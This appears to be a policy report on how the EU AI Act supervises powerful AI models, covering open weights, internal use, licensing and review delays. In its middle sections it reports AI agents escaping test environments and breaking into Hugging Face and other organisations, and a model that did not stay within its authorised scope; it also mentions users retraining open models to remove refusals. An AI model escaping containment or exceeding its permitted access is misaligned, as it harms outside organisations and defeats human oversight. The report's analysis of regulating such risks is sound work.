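### Misuse of a hosted model

Larkfield 4 runs on Larkfield's own servers, so the company can add a filter, close an account or switch off a feature, and the change applies to every customer at once. Suppose criminals use the model to write fraudulent messages that cost victims €100,000 a day, and would continue for a year if nothing changed. If a better filter ended the fraud after ten weeks, victims would lose €7 million, but the filter would prevent another €29.5 million in losses, about 80% of the total. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a real filter would miss some messages and some criminals would switch to another company's model, but a late correction would still clearly be worth having.

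A provider can keep more control by releasing a model in stages. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners to limit misuse and give security teams time to adapt. A company that knows each user can notice misuse sooner and cut off one user without affecting the rest. It can also widen access later if nothing goes wrong, which is easier than taking a model away from customers who have built products on it.

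All of this depends on keeping the weights secret. A thief who copied them could run Larkfield 4 without the company's filters or monitoring, and Larkfield could do no more to stop misuse than a company that had published its weights.

### Published weights

Some providers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. Researchers can then examine the models, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company. But the providers cannot change or switch off the downloaded copies.

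Suppose Larkfield had published the weights on 1 June and the Commission requested withdrawal in August. Larkfield could delete the files from its website and ask Hugging Face and similar platforms to do the same. New users would have more trouble finding the model, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have it, and some of them would probably share it. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a provider can do none of these to copies that other people have downloaded.

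A request for better safeguards would not help much either. Larkfield could publish a safer version, but a criminal would have no reason to install it. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Mondaq lists whether safeguards can be removed and how a provider distributes its model among the factors that can influence systemic risk under the Act.

The useful time to supervise an open-weight model is therefore before its weights are published. The provider should judge the risk from a version without safeguards, because a determined attacker will remove them. It could also host the model for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. The Act does not require this delay in general, but its duty to reduce systemic risks might require it in a particular case. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025)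 confirms that the open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the duty still applies to them.

Publishing a model is less of a problem if the model adds little to what attackers can already download. Withdrawing one of several equally capable open models would achieve almost nothing. A regulator should therefore worry most about the first open model with a dangerous new ability, which also has the shortest record of use to learn from.

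### Help that an attacker keeps

Cutting off access works best against people who need the model every day, such as a fraud gang. Someone stuck on one step in making a pathogen might get the answer in an afternoon and never log in again. If Larkfield closed that person's account in August, they would still know what the model had explained in June.

How long such help stays dangerous depends on what it is. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose much of their value once the software's owners fix the flaw, so defenders can reduce the risk without changing the model. That is why it made sense for Anthropic to try to give security teams a head start. Knowledge of a laboratory technique does not lose its value in the same way, and vaccines take far longer to develop than software updates.

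Later action still helps because there may be more than one attacker. If ten groups would each obtain dangerous help at regular intervals over a year, a correction after ten weeks would come too late for about two of them but keep the other eight from getting it. That would be a good result for fraud, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, where even two groups are too many.

The provider's own monitoring might catch a suspicious user within hours, but the Commission will rarely be that fast. The AI Office may not receive the full Model Report until three weeks after release. For this kind of risk, supervision after release has to work mainly by changing what the provider does beforehand.

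### Harm during internal use

Some harm occurs before there is a product on sale to correct. Companies often use their strongest models internally for months before anyone else can. According to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. ECO reports that more than 700 agents took part. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek attributes those breaches to a configuration error at a testing partner, which gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

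The AI Office may not hear of such incidents from the companies. Virkkunen said in November that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. On 31 July, however, a Commission official had said that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements can be true, because Virkkunen was also talking about other companies, and a company may report one incident without having noticed another. Either way, the Commission learns of a break-in after it has happened.

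### Does the AI Act cover these incidents?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also says these activities are not subject to the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made the same argument to Euronews and said the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing with rogue agent escapes".

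Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. The phrase does not describe the agents that got loose on the internet, because neither company planned to test them on the victims.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Commission official who accepted part of the companies' argument: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

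The comparison is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but its text does not clearly cover this case. The Act's rules for models apply to providers that place a model on the market, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The Act also covers foreign AI systems if people use their output in the EU, but the victim of an attack hardly "uses" the system's output. Even if a court decided that the victim does, this rule concerns AI systems and would not by itself trigger the duties for models.

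#### Internal use as placing on the market

The Commission could argue instead that a company places a model on the market when it starts using the model internally. Pistillo sets out the steps:

1. A model that staff use for real work is usually part of an AI system, because it needs tools and access to data.
2. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
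3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has also placed the model on the market.

If this is right, the duties for models start with internal use, even without a public release. According to *Recital 97*, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

There are several objections to applying the Act to internal use. Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them. Article 2 covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but it covers models only when a provider places them on the market. The July 2026 amendments did not change that wording, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It is also unclear whether an experiment run by American staff on American servers is "use in the Union". Pistillo accepts that the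 natural meaning of "placing on the market" does not readily include internal use, although he finds the argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive.

Even on his reading, testing before internal use begins would remain exempt. The result in the OpenAI case may therefore depend on whether staff were already using the model for ordinary work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. "Internal-only" means OpenAI had not released the model, but staff could have been using it for ordinary work or only testing it.

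#### The exemption for scientific research

OpenAI could also point to the word "research", because Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from work to develop products or improve production. Under that law, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year.

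By analogy, a small model built to study how deceptive behaviour arises would be exempt, while a model used to improve a company's commercial training methods would not. Pistillo concedes that the line is hard to draw, because pure research may end up in the next product and some scientific projects are very large. If a court looked for controlled conditions, OpenAI would struggle to show that agents inside another company's systems were operating under them.

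#### A failure of risk assessment

The Commission's most promising argument concerns the models that the two companies already sell, because Article 55 also covers the risks of developing a systemic-risk model. If OpenAI's internal model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and officials could argue that the test took place after release.

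The argument is simpler if Anthropic had already released the model it was testing, because the exemption for testing before release would not cover those tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and went back to April.

If the incidents show a failure of risk assessment, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, the company breaks the Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of an escape. The break-in is evidence of that failure. Cyber offence and loss of control are two of the four risks named in the Code, so a signatory can't easily claim it had no reason to consider them.

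However, an escape does not prove that the assessment was inadequate. KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, which a careful company might also have missed. The configuration error in Anthropic's tests seems easier to blame on poor checks, but Anthropic could argue that its partner made the mistake. The Commission would have to show what the companies knew, what they tested and which precautions they skipped.

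The Commission also faces a timing problem, because the incidents happened before it could impose fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, so the companies could argue that no fine is possible for conduct that ended in July. The Commission would then need to show that the infringement continued, for instance because a company kept using test environments it knew to be inadequate. The companies' answers to its November questions could help to settle whether it did.

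The Commission therefore has a reasonable case where a company was testing a model it already sold, or a closely related one. The case is much weaker if the model came from a new pre-training run, and very weak if the company has never released a model. Legislators could remove most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the Act. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and the EU Act contains no equivalent.

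### Corrections that carry over to the next model

The strongest reply to the criticism that supervision comes too late is that many of the duties concern how a company works, so a correction prompted by one model can carry over to later ones. Larkfield would use the same security team, test environments, monitoring and release committee for Larkfield 5 as for Larkfield 4, so better isolation of its tests should protect outsiders for both models.

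In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That question applies to every model a company tests, including those it never releases.

A correction that works on one model may fail on a stronger one. A locked-down test environment may hold today's agents but not next year's, and a filter designed for written questions may miss an agent that carries out the same dangerous task step by step. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the scientific panel warned the Commission that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

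Carry-over does not help people already harmed, nor does it protect anyone from copies of published weights or from another company that has not learned the same lesson. It is most useful for faults that a provider is likely to repeat, such as poor containment, and least useful for a danger that would cause irreversible harm the first time.

### Does the prospect of a fine change decisions before release?

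A provider that expects a fine for a careless release may take more care beforehand, so the power to fine providers after release can also reduce risk before it. The effect depends on the size of the fine, the chance of getting one and the cost of taking more care. Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of €2 billion, so that its maximum fine is €60 million, and that another month of testing would cost it €15 million in lost sales. If the company thought only about the fine, it would test for another month only if the chance of the maximum fine were at least 25%. With a 10% chance, the expected fine would be only €6 million, and it would release the model without the extra testing.

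Managers also think about lawsuits, their reputation, and the risk that the Commission restricts their product, and some care about safety for its own sake. But the calculation shows why a high maximum fine may not be enough. The threat will have little effect if companies expect few cases, long delays and small fines, and the dispute over testing makes a fine for internal incidents look even less likely.

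In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision shows that a provider can stop its own release over bad test results without a regulator's order. It also suggests that any changes OpenAI had made since July had not removed its models' tendency to overstep their limits, although its tests did detect the problem.

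No public evidence as of early December 2026 links the decision to the AI Act. The timing is consistent with a link, since the Commission's enforcement powers had begun about eight weeks before the report. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution after the Hugging Face break-in that could also explain the decision, including the risk of another incident. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the break-in, a claim the company calls completely without merit.

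Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos raise the same difficulty. Mondaq points out that guidance on reducing systemic risk includes staged access among its suggested measures, and that Anthropic has signed the Code. Anthropic's conduct therefore matched the European rules, but the company said it was acting to limit misuse and let defenders adapt. It might have restricted the model in the same way without the Act.

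Outsiders cannot easily tell when deterrence has worked, because a company that cancels a release has no finished Model Report to submit. Better evidence would be internal records in which managers discussed the Commission's likely response, or a pattern of companies delaying releases for safety reasons in the EU but not elsewhere. The Commission could ask OpenAI for the records of its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company might argue that the Act does not cover tests of a model it never released.

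## Would a licence before release work better?

A fine makes a provider more careful only if the provider expects to be fined. A licence doesn't depend on that expectation, because the provider cannot sell the model until an authority approves it. Researchers and policy institutes proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023 and 2024, and a senior White House official raised the idea in May 2026. The EU never came close to requiring licences.

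### How the EU came to have no licence

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their use, and a model that can write poems, code and legal letters has no single use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament was still working on its position.

The Parliament voted on that position on 14 June 2023. Before releasing a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large general-purpose model, every provider would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register the model in an EU database. But the provider would have judged for itself whether it had met these duties.

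France, Germany and Italy objected even to this. In November 2023, near the end of the final negotiations, they circulated a joint paper arguing that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had young AI companies to protect, notably Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

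The compromise of December 2023 combined parts of each side's position. It imposed binding duties on providers, with a stricter set for the most capable models, and gave the Commission the power to fine providers. It kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance.

The argument continued after the deal. Later that month, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, according to *EU competition chief defends Artificial Intelligence Act after Macron's attack*, TodayHeadline's copy of a Financial Times report. France, Germany and Italy were discussing whether to seek changes or block the law. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition and digital chief, replied that clear rules would help developers. The Parliament and the Council still approved the Act in spring 2024.

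Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Parliament's position included official approval for models, so the negotiators had no licensing requirement to bargain over. Three large member states resisted even self-assessed duties, so a licence would have had little chance of adoption. This history explains why the EU has no licence, but it is weak evidence about whether one would work.

### What a licence would add

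The best-known approval system for medicines began after a company tested its own product badly. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine, which contained a poison used in antifreeze, killed more than 100 people before inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, opens with this case. Massengill chose what to test for, and the providers of AI models still have much of that freedom.

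In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA refused. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used this weak power to keep thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. *Certified Safe* puts the number in the United States at 17. In 1962 Congress extended the FDA's review period to 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

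Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could keep thalidomide off the US market without proving it was dangerous, but the Commission has to show danger before it can urgently stop an AI model. A licence would help most when nobody knows whether a model is safe, which is common when a model has new abilities.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most influential early case for licensing AI models. It contrasted penalties, which come after a breach, with licences, which are required beforehand and are common in aviation, power generation and banking. One reason it gave was that models can spread quickly. After Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers on application in February 2023, users posted the weights online within a week. A licence that applied only to a full public release would have come too late to prevent this.

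They thought a licence suitable only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies' computer systems, which strengthens the evidence of harm. It is harder to judge whether other methods are inadequate, because the EU has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

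A licence would also change who has to produce information, and when. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's treatment of high-risk medical devices. The FDA can inspect a company's data and processes, and the company must prove its case at several "approval gates", including one before it tests a product on people. The British institute recommended a similar gate, with third-party audits, for foundation models before they reach the market, and a second gate for the riskiest products that use these models.

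The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thought regulators could learn most from the FDA's ability to make companies produce information. A drug company that withholds a trial result risks losing the drug's approval, whereas an AI provider that leaves a bad test result out of its Model Report risks a fine. But the AI Office first has to notice the omission, and by then the model may be on sale.

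*Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A company planning to train a model above a set amount of computation applies for permission to train. It describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows how it will prevent theft.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
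3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. If the model passes, the company receives a document stating how it may release the model and what it must keep doing afterwards.

The second step is useful because the regulator sets the requirements before anyone has seen the results, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice the company sets them.

### Can tests show that a model is safe?

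A licence would be only as reliable as the tests used to grant it. Aircraft certifiers know roughly how much stress a wing must survive, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how much help with a pathogen is too much. A model may also pass a test because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. *Certified Safe* lists two problems of this kind among its five main obstacles: writing a complete list of requirements, and creating experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

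In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described evaluation methods as at an early stage and warned that shallow audits could create false assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended an approval gate, and later found that evaluations alone were not enough to establish whether products built on these models were safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The recommendation and the finding are compatible, because a regulator could also demand safeguards, security and monitoring. But the regulator would still have to decide what evidence should be enough for approval, which is difficult.

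Tests have improved since 2023, but so have the models, and regulators should expect to block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. Suppose companies submit 100 models and five are dangerous. If the tests catch four out of five dangerous models and wrongly flag one in ten harmless ones, the regulator will block four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones. It will also approve one dangerous model, which customers may trust more because an authority has approved it.

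That may still be a good trade-off. If a wrong refusal means six weeks of extra testing for a company and a wrong approval could kill thousands of people, most people would accept several wrong refusals to prevent one disaster. It is a bad trade-off if the dangerous models would only have caused a little more fraud, which the provider could have stopped after release. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for a few severe and irreversible harms and much weaker for the wide range of risks that the AI Act covers.

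Medicines regulators also weigh benefits. A toxic drug may be acceptable for a cancer with no other treatment but not for a headache. The AI Now Institute pointed out that there is no agreement on what counts as efficacy for AI. A regulator could probably judge whether a model adds to the risk of a biological attack, but it could hardly add up everything that millions of users might do with the model. A workable licence would therefore have to focus on whether the model's danger stays below certain limits.

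A regulator also needs people who can do this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that an EU agency for AI would need far more money than Britain's aviation regulator, which had £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, or its nuclear regulator, which had about £90 million and 700 staff. The AI Office is far smaller than either. If the EU introduced a licence without expanding the Office, reviews of models would be superficial or slow.

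### Capture

A regulator that depends on the industry for expertise can start to see problems the way the industry does, which economists and lawyers call regulatory capture. The companies that train the most advanced models know the most about them, and they can offer government testers much higher salaries.

Aviation shows that this can happen in a respected approval system. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, but that count omits crashes abroad. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing's own employees. Certification did not stop Boeing, which was under commercial pressure, from playing down a dangerous piece of software. Two crashes, off Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people.

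The cost of a licence can also benefit large companies. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 commentary, argues that big firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. Supporters of licensing accept much of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed the cost of compliance as a limitation and suggested lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies. Several of these researchers worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft when they wrote the paper, so their employers might have gained from a licence, although that does not make the argument wrong.

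If the licence threshold were 10^25 operations, a start-up that used far less than that for training would not need a licence, so the rule would mostly affect companies that can already spend very large sums. The burden would be greater for a well-funded newcomer with one model than for Google, which could earn money from older products while it waited for a licence.

### Delay, and models that stay out of Europe

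The Out of Control commentary compares AI with the beta blocker propranolol, a heart medicine that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The commentary cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that regulators have a lasting incentive to be cautious, because they get blamed when a drug harms people but rarely when people die waiting for one that works.

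The commentary contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months in which an AI model is released and replaced. This exaggerates the likely delay, because the drug figure covers everything from discovery onwards, including years of trials. The EU's medicines agency has had at most 210 days for a standard review, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. Even 210 days would be far too slow for a model whose successor may arrive in three months.

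How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they can use in the meantime. A patient with no other treatment loses a great deal. Someone waiting a few weeks for a slightly better model still has the old one, so they lose only the improvement during that time. The loss could be large in medicine or research if the new model can do something no other can, or for a security team trying to find the flaws in its software before attackers do. A licensing system could allow such users early access, but the regulator would then have to supervise that access as well.

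A company can avoid the wait by not releasing its model in Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld a Llama model that could process images from Europe, citing the unpredictability of European rules. A licence requirement would give companies another reason to stay out, especially those whose main market is the United States. It would also protect Europeans only in part, since a criminal in another country could use a model withheld from Europe to attack a European hospital, even if the hospital's own security staff could not use it. But most large providers would find it expensive to leave a market of about 450 million people, and they already accept duties they dislike to stay in it.

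### Internal use

A licence for release would not have stopped the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because they happened during testing. A longer wait before release could increase the risk of more break-ins if the company's engineers kept using the model while the regulator examined it.

Anderljung and colleagues, who supported licensing, wrote that a licence for deployment alone might be inadequate, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally at a smaller scale. They suggested also licensing development, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. Other fields have similar rules. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone flies it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept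 inspections. A company needs permission to run trials of a medicine as well as to sell it.

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before training for the same reason, but still lists unauthorised internal use as the first of its five obstacles. A model on a company's own servers is harder for an inspector to find than an aircraft on a runway. Enforcing such a rule would require access to computing records, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps inspections, which the Commission has no power to carry out at model providers.

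The stage at which a licence is required therefore matters as much as whether one is required. A release licence addresses misuse by customers and the publication of dangerous weights. A development licence also addresses theft and escaped agents, but it involves officials in research before anyone knows what the model can do and would conflict with the AI Act's exemption for research and testing.

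### What other governments require before release

Governments differ widely in what they require before a company can offer a powerful model to the public.

| Regime | What must happen before release | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | The provider notifies the Commission and tests the model itself | Not as part of the procedure; an urgent order needs apparent infringement and danger |
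| EU, medicines | The company submits its evidence and waits for authorisation | Yes |
| China, generative AI services for the public | The provider completes a security assessment and files the service with the authorities | In practice, yes |
| United States, federal government | Nothing; the company may offer up to 30 days of access | No |
| United Kingdom | Nothing; the company may let a government institute test the model | No |
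| California | A large developer publishes a safety framework and, by release, a report on the model | No |
| New York, from 2027 | A large developer publishes its safety plans | No |

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its interim rules of August 2023 apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The procedure is officially a filing, but the authorities test the service and can withhold registration, so it works much like approval. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, which suggests that official checks before release can coexist with a busy market. China's experience is less useful as evidence about catastrophic risks, because the assessment concentrates on content, including political content, and the rules do not cover research or services that a company keeps in-house.

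Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release since 2024, under agreements with the developers. Such testing depends on a good relationship. The company decides how much access to give and can release the model even if the institute has concerns, but it can also share sensitive details without fear that they will lead to a fine.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

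#### The American "FDA for AI"

In May 2026, the US federal government briefly appeared to be moving towards a licence. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs.

The draft order that followed was much weaker. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that companies could have chosen to give the government access to their models for 90 days before launch. The National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic spying, would have carried out classified tests. A clause ruled out interpreting the order as a licence. President Trump cancelled the signing on the day it was planned, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. The Washington Post reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon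 Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him shortly before.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the period to a maximum of 30 days and kept participation voluntary, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases. He also understood the order to cover only models with a marked advance in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not every new version.

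The delay might be longer than Sacks suggested. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the 30 days come before the company shares the model with trusted partners, and that public release usually follows the partner phase. Whether the review delays the release depends on how much of it overlaps with work the company would have done anyway.

In July the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). If the EU introduced a licence soon, it would therefore do so without the US, where most of the leading providers are based.

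### What a 30-day or 90-day review would have meant in 2026

The two American figures give a rough idea of how long a compulsory review would delay a release. The table applies them to the four leading models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released or announced in September 2026. It assumes that each review began on the day the company was ready to release or announce the model, and ended in approval.

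| Model | Actual date | After a 30-day review | After a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 October | 30 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 October | 2 December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 October | 21 December |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 October | 29 December |

A fixed delay would not slow the companies' development. After the first wait, European customers would still get a new model every few weeks, but each would arrive one or three months late. A new model becomes the most capable about every seven weeks, so if the EU alone required a 90-day review, its users would often be nearly two leading models behind.

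A review could also still be running when the next model is ready. Claude Opus 5 was ready by 24 July, so a 90-day review starting that day would have lasted until 22 October. When its successor, Opus 5.5, was ready on 22 September, Anthropic might have withdrawn the application for Opus 5. Europeans would then never have received that model, and the regulator would have wasted two months of work. A 30-day review would have finished on 23 August, leaving Opus 5 on sale for a month before Opus 5.5 was ready.

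A shorter review needs more people at once. If a thorough evaluation takes eight people two months, as in the earlier illustration, finishing it in 30 days takes about 16 people. Counting the two cheaper models from that month, the regulator would have had six reviews open on 30 September and needed about 96 evaluators. A 90-day review needs only five or six people per model, but seven reviews would have been open on the same day, including the one for Opus 5. They would have occupied about 37 people, nearly all of the AI Office's safety unit, leaving almost nobody to handle incidents or Model Reports.

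The regulator's workload would depend more on how many models it reviewed than on how long each review took. Sacks understood the American order to cover only models with a marked new ability. Under that rule, the regulator might have had to examine one or two models in September. But someone would have to decide which models qualified before testing them properly. CyberScoop notes that the American order gives AI companies considerable influence over that decision.

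The delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with the company's own testing. Suppose Larkfield gives the regulator its finished model on 4 May 2027, the day its external evaluators start. A 30-day review would end on 3 June, two days after the planned release. A 90-day review would end on 2 August, two months late. A 30-day review seems workable for a company that already follows the Code's testing periods, provided that the regulator has enough staff and the company does not change the model during the review.

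The calculation leaves out what the reviews would have found. A month of testing might reveal a weak safeguard, but it would probably not show how a model behaves over a year of use by millions of people. The calculation also leaves out the first models with a new ability, which a regulator would probably want more time to review than an update.

### The Commission's position

The Commission has not publicly asked for a licence. Virkkunen presents the AI Act as a way to keep dangerous, untested systems off the market. She told TVN24 that countries now reluctant to regulate AI would soon change their minds because of the risk of very serious incidents. In October 2026 she responded to AI executives who warn that their technology could wipe out humanity. According to the Swiss news agency AWP, she said such statements might be marketing, but a company that calls its system very dangerous should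 not put it on the market.

That principle is sensible, and the Code of Practice already contains something similar, but it works badly as an incentive. A company that publishes an alarming test result can come under pressure to hold back its model, while a competitor that never ran the test avoids that pressure. A licence would require both to provide the same evidence.

Other European politicians want more action, but not necessarily a licence. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews (*Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). A licence could be one way to slow development across the industry, but that is a different aim from approving each model. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of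 the existing Act.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that, in a debate on 22 October, members disagreed about how far to regulate AI and how much responsibility companies should bear. Several members compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, and there was broad support for talks with the United States and China. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, wanted closer international work on evaluating and verifying models. Shared tests would be useful whether models are licensed before release or supervised afterwards, and a licence could hardly work without them.

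The Commission also defended its withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. Some members wanted the proposal reinstated. Without it, victims must rely on national liability rules and the EU's general law on defective products, so providers have one less reason to test for another month.

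## How could supervision be made faster without a licence?

Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing the frontier" in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She did not propose a licence or an amendment to the AI Act. She was worried about hacking tools that hostile states would soon have, and about models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reported that she also committed the EU to work with Canada, the UK and other partners on testing and verifying models, early warning and AI security.

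The AI Office would have more time for each model if the industry slowed down, but the companies would have to agree to do so. EU competition law generally forbids competitors from limiting technical development together, so the Commission could at least clarify what the companies may agree on.

Other proposals would start supervision earlier or give officials better evidence. The table shows what the Commission or its AI Office could do now, what a revised Code of Practice could add for signatories, and what would need a change to the Act.

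| Option | Now | With a revised Code | With a change to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access to models | Voluntary agreements | Signatories promise access before release | Every provider must give it |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Voluntary agreements | Signatories accept them | Compulsory teams, perhaps with power to stop a model |
| Notice before release | Informal requests for release dates | Signatories deliver the full Model Report earlier | A waiting period for every provider |
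| Checks on computation and test results | Requests for records, repeat tests | Signatories keep records in a standard form | Access to cloud companies' records |
| Public taxonomy of safety decisions | A template for questions | Signatories explain each decision | The same duty for non-signatories |
| Criteria for urgent orders | Published guidelines | Little | A clear legal basis for the orders |
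| Other governments' test results | Sharing arrangements | Signatories consent to sharing | Foreign tests can replace a Commission evaluation |

### Standing access to models

The Commission currently has to request access each time it wants to evaluate a model. With standing access, Larkfield would set up an account for the AI Office once and add each new model as soon as the company's own testers had it. Both sides would agree on connection speed, logging and confidentiality terms in advance. Finland and Estonia asked for something close to this before EU leaders met in Dublin in November 2026. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which draws on a Politico report, quotes their letter as calling for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

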